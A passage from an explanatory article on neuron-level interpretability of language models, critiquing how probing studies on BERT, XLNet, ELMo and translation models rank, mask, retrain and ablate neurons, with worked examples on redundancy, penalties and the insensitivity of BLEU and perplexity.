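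The penalties cannot be the whole explanation, however. The probe for semantic tags had the same penalties as the one for parts of speech and about as many training sentences, yet the random fifth scored 64.3 percent for semantic tags and 28.5 percent for parts of speech. In the recurrent model ELMo, the supertag probe had the same weak penalties as in BERT, but the top fifth scored 68.2 percent and the random fifth only 41.2. A fifth of ELMo is 614 neurons and a fifth of BERT is nearly 2,000, so the number of neurons may matter as well as the percentage.

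Durrani and colleagues later added another control, choosing the 20 percent of neurons by the size of their weights instead of by the label-by-label algorithm. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 67.9 percent, between the accuracies for the random and the top neurons. For semantic tags it was 61.6 percent, slightly below the accuracy for the random neurons. The way a ranking combines the weights for different labels can therefore change the result considerably, even with the same probe.

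### A drop without any loss of information

A probe can also score low after masking when the remaining neurons contain everything it needs. Suppose a probe distinguishes present from past tense with four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 are both +1 for present-tense verbs and −1 for past-tense verbs. Neurons 3 and 4 always have the value 4, so they carry no information. The weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the probe answers "present" when the weighted sum is positive and "past" when it is negative.

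| Input to the probe | Sum for a present-tense verb | Sum for a past-tense verb | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four neurons | 1 + 1 + 4 − 4 = 2 | −1 − 1 + 4 − 4 = −2 | 100% |
| Neuron 4 at zero | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | −1 − 1 + 4 = 2 | 50% |
| Neuron 1 at zero | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 | −1 + 4 − 4 = −1 | 100% |

Setting neuron 4 to zero leaves neuron 3's contribution of 4 uncancelled, so the probe classifies every verb as present tense. If the two tenses are equally common, accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent. The other neurons still contain all the information about tense, and a new probe trained on neurons 1, 2 and 3 reaches 100 percent again, for example with weights 1, 1 and 0. Zeroing neuron 1, which does encode tense, has no effect because neuron 2 is a copy. Masking one neuron at a time would therefore identify neuron 4 as essential, though it is useless for detecting tense, and miss neurons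 1 and 2.

The problem in this example is that zero replaces a neuron that is always 4. Subtracting each neuron's average before training would help, because zero would then be its normal value, but this is not always enough. Suppose neurons 3 and 4 are instead both +4 or both −4, at random for each word. Their averages are already zero, and they still carry no information about tense. Setting neuron 4 to zero makes the sum 6 or −2 for a present-tense verb and 2 or −6 for a past-tense verb, so accuracy is again 50 percent.

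Penalties on the weights make such cases less likely. The weights 1, 1, 0 and 0 give the same predictions as the original weights at a lower penalty, so a well-trained probe with penalties would not keep the useless pair. But real neurons are seldom completely useless, and a probe may use one neuron partly to cancel another. Weaker penalties allow more of this cancelling.

The same problem arises when researchers rank a classifier's input features and remove them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) demonstrates it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The experimenters used the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell fairly quickly when the classifier stayed fixed, but when they retrained it after each removal, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. *Revisiting the robustness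 of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024), a study of time-series classifiers, likewise warns that a fall in accuracy may reflect the unfamiliar test data instead of the loss of relevant input. Retraining removes this problem but can understate the importance of the removed features because, as *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out, a new classifier can use redundant features that the original one ignored.

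The Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues doesn't need inputs set to zero, because leaving out neuron 4 in effect turns it into a probe trained on the other three neurons. This doesn't work for a linear probe, because its weight for neuron 3 depends on neuron 4 being present.

### Choosing the penalties by the size of the gap

Circularity in the choice of penalties also weakens the masking results for BERT. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* presents the gap between A_top and A_bottom as support for the ranking, but the penalties came from a search that favored probes with a large gap at the same 20 percent cut-off. The search score S is half this gap minus half the accuracy lost to the penalties, so a probe with a gap 10 points wider scores higher even if the penalties lower its accuracy by 9 points.

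Suppose, for example, that ten neurons are identical, each +1 in the present tense and −1 in the past. One probe gives each neuron a weight of 0.1. Another gives two neurons a weight of 0.5 each and the rest zero. Both probes always classify the tense correctly when they receive all ten neurons. The L2 penalty is lower for the first probe, and the L1 penalty is the same for both.

With the first probe, any two neurons sum to +0.2 or −0.2, which gives the correct answer. A_top and A_bottom are both 100 percent, and S is 0. With the second probe, the top two neurons also give the correct answer, but the bottom two have no weight, so A_bottom is 50 percent, the level of chance. S is 25, and the search selects the second probe. The researcher then finds a 50-point gap between the top and bottom neurons, even though the neurons are identical.

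Testing on new sentences guards against overfitting to particular sentences, but not against a gap caused by the probe's weights. In BERT, the part-of-speech probe scored 90.3 percent with the top fifth of neurons and 18.0 percent with the bottom fifth on the development data, and 90.2 and 16.9 percent on the test data, so the gap is not an accident of the particular sentences. In the example with ten copies, however, the gap would also be 50 points on any new set of sentences, because the selected probe has unevenly distributed weights and these stay the same during testing.

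It is also unclear what the search measured. In their text, Durrani and colleagues define A_top as the accuracy of the trained probe with the other neurons masked, but their pseudocode trains a new probe on the masked data before measuring accuracy. The two procedures can give very different values. The pseudocode also does not specify a separate set of sentences for computing S.

Dalvi and colleagues also found a gap when they chose their penalties by hand, mainly to preserve the accuracy of the full probe, so the search alone does not explain it. The random control is somewhat more independent than the comparison with the bottom neurons, because S does not include its accuracy. But a penalty that concentrates the weights on a few neurons will usually make a random fifth of the neurons fail too.

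A better check is to score a ranking with a probe that wasn't used to produce it. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, argue that a classifier tends to favor rankings from methods similar to itself. Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, training them on the selected neurons instead of masking the rest. In some cases, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with neurons in random or even reversed order than the linear probe was with its own ranking. In others, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one. A high score can thus reflect a good probe as well as a good ranking, so a fair comparison needs the same probe for every ranking.

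## Retraining the classifier on the surviving neurons

When a masked probe receives only the bottom 10 percent of a translation model's neurons, it labels 15.8 percent of English words with the correct part of speech. A new probe trained on the same neurons reaches 80.6 percent, because it can learn weights suited to those 200 neurons.

To retrain a probe, the researcher deletes the unwanted neurons from every recorded vector, for both training and test sentences, and fits a new classifier to the shorter vectors. After retraining, a useless neuron left without its counterpart, as in the four-neuron example, does no harm.

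### The bottom tenth of a recurrent model

Dalvi and colleagues retrained probes for every model and property in their masking tests. The table gives their accuracies in percent. The last column shows the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent tag.

| Model and property | All | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English parts of speech | 93.5 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
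| Translation, French parts of speech | 93.2 | 88.4 | 72.1 | 91.1 | 81.8 | 92.8 |
| Translation, German parts of speech | 93.6 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 89.3 |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1 | 85.6 | 73.4 | 87.8 | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| Translation, French morphology | 88.0 | 73.5 | 65.8 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 89.5 |
| Translation, German morphology | 87.3 | 79.3 | 75.4 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Language model, English parts of speech | 92.9 | 85.8 | 62.4 | 89.4 | 79.2 | 91.6 |
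| Language model, French parts of speech | 92.4 | 83.7 | 61.8 | 87.8 | 77.4 | 92.8 |
| Language model, German parts of speech | 92.3 | 87.2 | 41.7 | 90.4 | 76.5 | 89.3 |
| Language model, English semantic tags | 86.0 | 78.9 | 67.8 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Language model, French morphology | 90.1 | 79.5 | 61.6 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 89.5 |
| Language model, German morphology | 86.5 | 78.3 | 66.1 | 83.0 | 77.1 | 83.7 |

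The top neurons do better than the bottom ones in every row, but the bottom neurons also recover much of the full accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across the neurons, with more of it in the top ones. The results give this some support. If only the top tenth carried information about parts of speech, a new probe on the bottom tenth could do little better than give every word the same tag, which scores 14.3 percent in English.

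The last column weakens the result. The best tenth of the translation model's neurons scores 89.1 percent on English parts of speech, below the 91.6 percent from looking up each word's most frequent tag, and even the best fifth falls slightly short. The bottom neurons score below this baseline for every model and property. Looking up a tag requires knowing only the word, not its context, so neurons that encoded only the word's identity, even imprecisely, could also score 80 percent. The bottom neurons' accuracy of 80.6 percent therefore does not show that they distinguish the verb "supports" from the noun.

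In the translation models, the classifier retrained on the top tenth of neurons exceeds the baseline by 2.1 points for German parts of speech and 1.4 points for English semantic tags. Those neurons must encode something beyond the usual tag of each known word. It could be context, or features such as word endings that help with unknown words. The baseline gives every unknown word the most common tag overall.

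### Whether translation models spread information more widely

The gap between the top and bottom 10 percent of neurons, averaged over parts of speech and semantic tags, is 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread the information more widely. They add that the difference could come from the architecture, since their translation encoders process text in both directions and their language models in only one.

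Much of the second average comes from the German language model, which has a gap of 45.5 points because a classifier retrained on its bottom tenth of neurons scores only 41.7 percent. Adding the next 5 percent of neurons raises this to 67.0, so a small group of nearly useless neurons at the end of the ranking causes most of the gap. Without German, the averages are 12.3 points for the translation models and 18.8 for the language models. For semantic tags, the translation model has the larger gap, at 12.2 points compared with 11.1 in the language model. The morphology results, which the published averages leave out, agree with Dalvi and colleagues, with gaps of 7.7 and 3.9 points in the translation models and 17.9 and 12.2 in the language models.

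The number of neurons may matter more than any of this. A language model with the same two layers of 500 neurons but only one direction has 1,000 neurons, so its bottom tenth is 100 neurons, against 200 in a translation model. Giving both probes 200 neurons compares a tenth of the translation model with a fifth of the language model. The average gaps are then 12.8 points for translation and 9.9 for language modeling, which reverses the order. We therefore can't tell from these data which kind of model distributes information more widely.

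### How many neurons are enough

Researchers can also use retraining to look for the smallest set of neurons that matches the whole model. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, a probe trained on all neurons sets the target accuracy, and its weights supply the ranking. New probes then receive the top 1 percent of neurons, the top 2 percent and so on, until one comes within a chosen tolerance of the target. For BERT, with 9,984 neurons across all layers, the results are:

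| Property | Accuracy, all neurons | Neurons, tolerance 0.5 | Accuracy | Neurons, tolerance 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.0 | 400 | 95.9 | 250 | 93.7 |
| Semantic tags | 92.1 | 400 | 92.1 | 250 | 91.4 |
| Chunking | 95.0 | 1,000 | 95.0 | 600 | 93.5 |
| CCG supertags | 92.2 | 1,500 | 92.4 | 698 | 91.7 |

The size of the "minimal" set depends heavily on the tolerance. Supertags need 1,500 neurons if the probe may lose half a point of accuracy and 698 if it may lose two. On the test data, however, the probe with 698 neurons is only 0.43 points below the full probe, so it meets the tighter tolerance too. The stopping decision presumably relied on other data, and accuracy changes so slowly in this range that a small difference between data sets can move the stopping point by hundreds of neurons. Durrani and colleagues later allowed a loss of one point and selected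 5 percent of BERT's neurons for parts of speech, more than the 4 percent that had been enough under the stricter tolerance.

The ranking of the tasks changes less with the tolerance than the neuron counts do. Under both tolerances, parts of speech and semantic tags need the fewest neurons and supertags the most. The paper concludes that simpler properties are localized in fewer neurons than syntax. The supertag result could also be due to the number of labels, since a probe may need more inputs to separate 1,272 labels than 44, wherever the information is encoded.

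A minimal set is minimal only for the ranking used to find it, because the search considers only sets of top-ranked neurons. When Durrani and colleagues took the same number of neurons from the Probeless ranking instead, accuracy on chunking in BERT fell from 95.0 to 90.4 percent. On part-of-speech tagging, the two rankings gave accuracies only half a percentage point apart. A better ranking might produce an even smaller set.

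### Which layers and which words

In the three transformers that Durrani and colleagues examined, the neurons selected for predicting a word's suffix lie mostly in the first two layers, those for parts of speech mainly in the lower layers, and those for supertags mainly in the upper layers. BERT's selected neurons are spread over more layers than XLNet's.

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* presents the distribution of a joint probe's neurons across layers as sharper evidence than the results of training a separate probe on each layer. In the transformer variant of ELMo, separate probes had predicted parts of speech best from layer 1 and almost as well from layers 2 and 3, whereas a joint probe on all layers took most of its neurons from layer 1. But the probe's L1 penalty may exaggerate the difference between layers. If three layers carry the same information,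 the penalty discourages using it more than once, so the probe will take it from the layer where it is slightly easier to read.

There is good evidence that layers repeat each other's information. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) trained a separate linear probe on each layer and counted the layers whose probes reached at least 99 percent of the performance of a probe trained on all layers. For word-labelling tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and chunking, up to 11 of BERT's 13 layers met this threshold. Each of these layers is a separate set of 768 neurons containing almost all the recoverable information, so the information is redundant in the strict sense. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another (the RTE task), no single layer of BERT met the threshold.

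The number of neurons needed also differs between kinds of words. Durrani and colleagues found that determiners and numbers need as few as 10 neurons each, while nouns and verbs need many more. In the earlier paper, interjections and the particle "to" needed fewer neurons than plural proper nouns. Durrani and colleagues explain that nouns and verbs need more neurons because they occur in many different contexts. They found the same pattern in multilingual BERT for English, German and French.

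Closed classes such as determiners have few members, however. A probe can find nearly all English determiners by recognizing "the", "a", "this" and a few other words, so ten neurons that help to identify those words would be enough, even if none of them encoded the category of determiner. These counts also depend on the penalties, because they come from the probe's weights. It is reasonable to conclude that a linear probe needs fewer inputs for closed classes, but it is less certain that the model represents them differently.

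The number of neurons needed for each label also shows how much the labels share neurons. XLNet and BERT both need about 400 neurons for parts of speech, but individual labels need far fewer in XLNet, so its neurons tend to serve one label each, while many of BERT's serve several. In the recurrent translation model, Dalvi and colleagues found that several neurons for finer morphological labels (third-person singular future and third-person plural future) corresponded to a single future-tense neuron in the part-of-speech ranking.

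### Random sets of the same size

The finding that 5 percent of neurons are enough would mean more if most sets of that size were not. Durrani and colleagues checked this by retraining probes on random neurons and on the bottom-ranked neurons, using 5 percent of all neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags and 10 percent for chunking. The accuracies for BERT and XLNet, in percent, are:

| Model and property | All | Top | Random | Bottom |
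|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, parts of speech | 96.2 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| BERT, semantic tags | 92.1 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| BERT, chunking | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| XLNet, parts of speech | 96.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| XLNet, semantic tags | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 88.8 |
| XLNet, chunking | 94.2 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 92.4 |

A classifier retrained on a random 5 percent of BERT's neurons scores 94.1 percent on part-of-speech tagging, whereas masking all but a random 20 percent, without retraining, gave 28.5 percent. For chunking in XLNet, the bottom-ranked neurons do slightly better than random ones. In multilingual BERT, the ranking makes almost no difference to English part-of-speech tagging. The top, random and bottom 5 percent of neurons score 94.6, 94.6 and 94.5 percent, and all neurons together score 94.5 percent.

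These differences are small partly because most words are easy to label. In BERT, the probe trained on the top neurons mislabels 4.1 percent of words and the one trained on the bottom neurons mislabels 6.8 percent, about two-thirds more. The top-ranked neurons are therefore more informative, but the bottom ones also carry the property.

If a probe works reliably on the random control sets, the property is unlikely to be carried by only a few neurons in the whole model. Suppose that ten of the 9,984 neurons carry the tense of a verb, and that any one of them is enough for the probe. A random 5 percent of the neurons would contain none of the ten about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the probe would then do no better than chance. About 60 neurons would have to carry tense for random sets to miss all of them only 5 percent of the time.

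These results could occur even if only a few neurons in each layer carried the property. Each BERT block adds its result to its input, so a coordinate often keeps much of its value from one layer to the next. If the same five coordinates carried tense in all 13 layers, there would be 65 such neurons, enough for most random sets to include one. Tense would still be localized in five of the 768 neurons in each layer. Drawing the random control neurons from a single layer avoids this problem.

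A classifier retrained on the bottom neurons does not always score well. Durrani and colleagues repeated the test after fine-tuning the models, or training them further on tasks such as sentiment classification. After XLNet was fine-tuned on a question-answering task (QNLI), the classifier scored 10.4 percent on parts of speech using the bottom 5 percent of neurons, but still scored 94.7 percent using the top 5 percent. After fine-tuning on sentiment, it scored 35.2 percent using the bottom neurons. With BERT's bottom neurons, the score stayed near 93 percent throughout. Durrani and colleagues infer that fine-tuning makes the information in XLNet less distributed.

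The result shows that retraining on the bottom neurons does not always give high accuracy. But 10.4 percent is so low that something else may be involved, since always guessing the most common English tag scored 14.3 percent in Dalvi and colleagues' data. The bottom neurons may have become nearly constant. They may also have kept some information at a scale so small that a probe would need larger weights than it can learn in the ten passes through the data that Durrani and colleagues allowed.

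### Removing neurons that resemble each other

Analyzing Redundancy selects neurons without ranking them. Dalvi and colleagues ran about 44,000 tokens of English newspaper text through BERT and XLNet and calculated the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |ρ| and grouped nearby neurons into clusters. They then kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained new probes on this reduced set.

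Removing 85 percent of BERT's neurons and 92 percent of XLNet's did not lower the average accuracy over eleven tasks. The paper describes the removed neurons as redundant, but these figures come from a distance threshold of 0.7, which allows neurons with a correlation of only about 0.3 into the same cluster. Each neuron in such a pair accounts for about 9 percent of the other's variance, so they are far from copies. The reduced set for BERT still has about 1,500 neurons, three times as many as the random sets that reached 94.1 percent on parts of speech. Testing whether the clusters contributed anything would require comparing the reduced set with a random 15 percent of the neurons.

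At a stricter threshold of 0.3 (a correlation of about 0.7), roughly 95 percent of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones. This fits the idea that a coordinate keeps much of its value from one layer to the next, and it means that joining all the layers into one long vector adds some redundancy to the data.

The same study reports that at least 92 percent of neurons are redundant for any given task. Dalvi and colleagues use "redundant" more broadly than most of the literature, because they also count neurons that are irrelevant to the task. A neuron that encodes nothing about parts of speech and a neuron that duplicates another can both be removed, but only the duplicate makes the information redundant. The 92 percent figure therefore shows how few neurons a probe needs, but not how many of the other neurons carry the same information.

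### Fewer neurons leave less room for memorizing

A probe that predicts 44 parts of speech from all 9,984 of BERT's neurons has about 439,000 weights, which gives it much more room to memorize words than a probe on 400 neurons, which has 17,600. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* measures the effect by selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its "control accuracy", or its accuracy when each word is given a random label instead. The random labels are as common as the real tags.

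| Property in BERT | Selectivity, all neurons | Selectivity, selected neurons | Control accuracy, all | Control accuracy, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 14.5 | 31.7 | 81.6 | 64.2 |
| Semantic tags | 5.8 | 27.2 | 86.3 | 65.0 |
| Chunking | 16.3 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 65.8 |
| CCG supertags | 7.3 | 15.1 | 84.8 | 77.3 |

The last two columns come from subtracting selectivity from accuracy. With all neurons, the probe learns the correct random label for 81.6 percent of words, so it could have scored well on real parts of speech largely by recognizing individual words. With 400 selected neurons, accuracy falls by 17 points on the random labels but by only 0.2 on the real ones. The probe's accuracy with the selected neurons is therefore better evidence that BERT encodes parts of speech than its accuracy with all neurons.

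Selectivity supports the ranking only if it is higher than for random sets of the same size, because a probe on any 400 neurons has fewer weights to memorize with than a probe on all of them. The higher selectivity alone is therefore not a sign that the ranking selected the right neurons, though the paper takes it as one. The low selectivity for supertags is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A probe with 1,500 inputs and 1,272 labels has 1.9 million weights, more than enough to explain why it memorizes more. The paper instead suggests that information about supertags is spread so widely that random neurons would also do fairly well.

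### A good probe with a bad ranking

A retrained probe can score well because the probe is good or because the neuron ranking is good. Antverg and Belinkov call confusing the two the first pitfall of neuron analysis. They studied 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and case, and layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. For each combination, they tested a linear probe and a Gaussian probe with seven rankings: the Gaussian, Probeless and weight-based rankings, each in normal and reversed order, and a random order. The probes received up to 150 of the layer's 768 neurons.

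Almost half of the combinations behave as hoped. With either probe, every ranking in its normal order does better than the random order, and the random order does better than every reversed ranking. In the rest, one probe outperforms the other even with neurons in random or reversed order. The Gaussian probe does better in one group, once it has enough neurons, and the linear probe does better in another. Where the Gaussian probe does worse, its accuracy sometimes falls as neurons are added, and can drop below that of always guessing the most common label.

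Memorization explains most of the Gaussian probe's advantage. Past a certain number of neurons, the linear probe was more selective in all 156 combinations. With 150 neurons, a Gaussian probe estimates 150 averages and 11,325 variances and covariances for each label, while a linear probe learns 150 weights, so the Gaussian probe can memorize more about individual words. It wins in most of the part-of-speech combinations, and Antverg and Belinkov note that function words such as pronouns and determiners are easy to memorize. The Gaussian probe fails where few or none of the informative neurons follow a bell-shaped distribution.

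Comparing the rankings on the same probe is fairer. Each probe was significantly more accurate with neurons from any of the three rankings than with random neurons, and significantly less accurate with neurons from a reversed ranking than with random ones. All three rankings therefore contain real information about which neurons encode an attribute. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it received only a few neurons, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. This is consistent with the Gaussian ranking's greedy search, which picks a few neurons that complement each other but considers an ever smaller share of the possible sets as the list grows.

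The results also make it harder to count the neurons that encode an attribute, because the count can depend on the kind of probe. If one kind reaches a given accuracy with 10 neurons and another needs 50, the attribute looks more localized with the first, although the model is the same.

### Small sets in large language models

Recent work often calls this approach sparse probing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes it as a neuron-ranking problem.

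Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes on the last-token hidden states of models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words, and trained the probes to tell the originals from the copies. They tested the probes on BLiMP, a collection of minimally different sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A probe is correct if it scores the grammatical sentence higher. This test is stricter than most in the field because the errors in BLiMP, such as a verb that disagrees with its subject, look quite different from the random damage in the training data.

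To find a small set of neurons, Wang and colleagues trained a probe with an L1 penalty on all layers together and strengthened the penalty until only a chosen share of the weights, between 0.5 and 0.01 percent, were nonzero. They then trained new probes on the selected neurons, with an L2 penalty, and on random sets of the same size, averaging over 30 random draws. Probes worked well with even about 10 selected neurons. Random sets also did better than chance, but the gap between selected and random neurons grew as the sets shrank. Wang and colleagues conclude that grammaticality is distributed across most layers and that a small subset of neurons carries a disproportionate share of it. About seven years earlier, Dalvi and colleagues had described part-of-speech information in recurrent models in much the same way.

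When many neurons carry weak signals, a probe on several hundred random neurons can combine enough of these signals to perform nearly as well as one on the best set. A probe on ten random neurons cannot, so the difference grows as the sets get smaller and the quality of each neuron matters more. Comparisons that keep 5 or 10 percent of a model's neurons, like those for BERT, are therefore poorly suited to detecting a small group of unusually informative neurons.

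Researchers sometimes treat a stable selection as evidence that they have found the right neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) trained probes to distinguish human writing from the output of six language models. This is not a linguistic property, but the method is the same. For each of the six models, 45 to 62 of 9,216 neurons appeared in at least 12 of 15 selections, and a probe on these neurons alone was 86.5 to 97.2 percent accurate. Any two selections had a Jaccard index (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) of about 0.7, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets. Two sets of 50 neurons with an index of 0.7 share about 41.

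Even a stable selection can leave out neurons that carry the same information. Suppose neurons 7 and 300 both carry tense, and neuron 300 has slightly more noise. A probe with an L1 penalty will choose neuron 7 nearly every time, although neuron 300 would do nearly as well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) looked for such alternatives among neurons inside the MLP blocks of Gemma 3 4B that earlier work had linked to false statements. The selected neurons predicted false statements on several data sets, as claimed. But 19 of the 22 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with other neurons, and selections on resampled data were only moderately stable. Rankings from probes with few and with many nonzero weights overlapped only weakly. The paper proposes five checks for any claim that a few neurons carry a behavior: correlations with other neurons, stability under resampling,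 agreement between sparse and dense rankings, baselines for interventions, and tests on other data sets.

### Whether the selected neurons are necessary

A retrained probe that does well shows that its neurons are sufficient for that kind of probe. Testing whether they are necessary requires removing them and retraining on the rest. For BERT, the result can largely be inferred from the bottom neurons, which alone give 93.2 percent on parts of speech. A probe trained on everything except the top 5 percent could ignore all but these neurons, so it should reach at least about 93.2 percent. A probe trained on all neurons reaches 96.2 percent, so the top neurons can be necessary for at most the last 3 points.

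The best-known claim about a single neuron comes from OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, which trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. A linear classifier with an L1 penalty, trained to predict a text's sentiment from these units, used surprisingly few of them, and one became known as the sentiment neuron. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) found that removing this neuron only marginally affected a classifier's ability to detect sentiment and sometimes improved it. The same classifier also did better with 100 random neurons than with the sentiment neuron alone. That comparison is uneven because it sets 100 inputs against one, but the removal result shows directly that the other neurons contain most of the information the classifier needs.

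Neither result shows which neurons the language model itself uses. When Antverg and Belinkov altered neurons inside multilingual BERT, the Gaussian ranking was generally the least effective of the three, even though it had supplied the best small sets of neurons for probes.

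## Zeroing neurons in the model and measuring BLEU or perplexity

Researchers test which neurons a model uses by setting some to zero and measuring how much worse its output becomes. Bau and colleagues ranked the 500 neurons in the top layer of a translation encoder and, after the encoder had finished, zeroed the chosen ones in every source word's hidden state. The decoder translated from the altered states without retraining, and the researchers computed BLEU over the whole test set. They repeated this with more and more neurons, starting once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, which gave two curves of translation quality.

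### Fifty neurons out of 500 or 2,000

Dalvi and colleagues produced the same two curves for their own translation models, using their cross-model ranking. The losses, in BLEU points, are:

| Study | Removed | Share of the ranked neurons or directions | Loss in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Top 50 neurons | 10% | 15 to 20 |
| Bau and colleagues | Bottom 50 neurons | 10% | 2 to 3 |
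| Bau and colleagues | Top 5 SVCCA directions | 1% | 15 |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Top 50 neurons | 2.5% | 15 to 20 |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Bottom 50 neurons | 2.5% | 0.5 |

Bau and colleagues' figures come from an English-Spanish model and hold for the MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg rankings. The researchers found similar trends in other language pairs.

Bau and colleagues ranked the 500 neurons of one layer, while Dalvi and colleagues ranked all 2,000 neurons of their encoder, so the percentages in the two studies aren't directly comparable. Both removed 50 neurons and lost about the same amount of BLEU, but 50 neurons are 10% of the first pool and 2.5% of the second, which makes Dalvi and colleagues' models seem to depend on a much smaller share of their neurons. The larger pool probably also explains why removing the bottom 50 does less harm in Dalvi and colleagues' models, since the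 last 50 of 2,000 are a more extreme selection than the last 50 of 500.

Even equal numbers of zeroed neurons are only roughly comparable. Zeroing a lower-layer neuron before the upper layer runs has a much larger effect than zeroing it afterwards, because it changes everything the upper layer computes from that neuron. Dalvi and colleagues do not specify which they did.

Removing five SVCCA directions lowers BLEU about as much as removing 50 neurons because each direction is a weighted combination of many neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each carry the same weak signal plus their own noise. Zeroing five of them leaves the signal in the other 95, but removing the direction that corresponds to the average of all 100 removes the signal from every neuron. In the English-Spanish model, nine of the top ten directions depend mainly on the identity of the word the encoder is processing, which accounts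 for 55 to 90 percent of their variance. Bau and colleagues infer that word identity is often distributed over many neurons, while a few neurons are enough to encode a word's position. The BLEU loss is consistent with this, although removing one direction is not directly comparable to removing one neuron.

Perplexity followed the same pattern as BLEU, rising much more when Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from the top of a language model's cross-model ranking than from the bottom. They also tried ranking the neurons of a German-English translation model by variance and by distance from the mean. Removing neurons from the top or bottom of either ranking damaged translation less than removing them from the top of the cross-model ranking. The cross-model ranking therefore does more than pick out the neurons whose values vary most.

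### Part-of-speech neurons and position neurons

Dalvi and colleagues then tested whether the neurons that a probe links to a linguistic property are also important for translation. They removed neurons from the English-French model in the order of a part-of-speech ranking and, separately, of a semantic-tag ranking. In both cases, this lowered BLEU less than removing neurons from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing them from the bottom. Following the semantic-tag ranking lowered BLEU slightly more than following the part-of-speech ranking.

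Several of the top cross-model neurons track a word's position in the sentence. The activation of neuron 1903, for example, is strongly negative at the beginning, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Some of the others correspond to relations, conjunctions, determiners and punctuation. In Bau and colleagues' English-Spanish model, position also accounts for 92 and 88 percent of the variance of the top two neurons by MaxCorr.

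Position probably matters so much because the decoder has to work out which source words to translate next. If it loses its place, it may skip or repeat whole phrases, which removes n-gram matches throughout the sentence. A decoder that loses only tense gets some verbs wrong but can leave the rest of the sentence intact. BLEU therefore drops most when the zeroed neurons affect many output words, whatever those neurons encode.

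A 15-point fall in BLEU after zeroing 50 neurons does not show that those neurons encode parts of speech, because zeroing position neurons would produce the same fall. The smaller loss from zeroing neurons chosen by the part-of-speech ranking could occur even if the model uses part-of-speech information. The model may use this information for fewer decisions, or it may use other neurons that also encode it.

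It is also unclear whether the part-of-speech neurons matter more than average. Zeroing them does more damage than zeroing the neurons at the bottom of the cross-model ranking, but those neurons are ranked last because they seem unimportant. Zeroing a random set would probably do more damage too, so the comparison needs a random ranking as a third reference point. The small difference between the two property rankings also doesn't show that translation depends more on meaning than on word class, since the two probes had different labels and different training data.

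Bau and colleagues' work on controlling translations illustrates how little BLEU responds to a change in a single property. They changed the activation of one tense neuron on past-tense verbs, and 67 percent of these verbs came out in the present tense in Spanish, but BLEU fell by only about 2 points. Removing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons, a tenth of the layer, lowers BLEU by 2 to 3 points. By BLEU alone, then, changing the tense of most of these verbs looks no worse than removing the layer's least important neurons.

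### How an average hides a lost property

Two calculations show how much damage perplexity and BLEU can hide when a property matters for only a few words.

Suppose a language model has an average loss of 3.00 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Its perplexity is e^3.00, or 20.1. Now suppose that ablation adds 3 nats to the loss on the 1 percent of tokens that depend on some property, and leaves all other tokens unchanged:

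new average loss = 3.00 + 0.01 · 3 = 3.03

new perplexity = e^3.03 = 20.7

On the affected tokens, the model assigns the correct word about a twentieth of its former probability, since e^3 is about 20. This is severe damage, yet perplexity rises by only 3 percent. Adding 0.03 nats to the loss on every token would produce the same perplexity, 20.7, although each correct word would keep 97 percent of its probability. Perplexity therefore does not show whether a model has lost one ability or become slightly worse at everything.

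Losing a grammatical distinction completely may raise perplexity even less. Suppose the model used to give almost all the probability to the correct verb form, "is" or "are", and now splits it equally between the two. The loss on that verb rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If 1 percent of tokens are such verbs, perplexity rises from 20.1 to 20.2.

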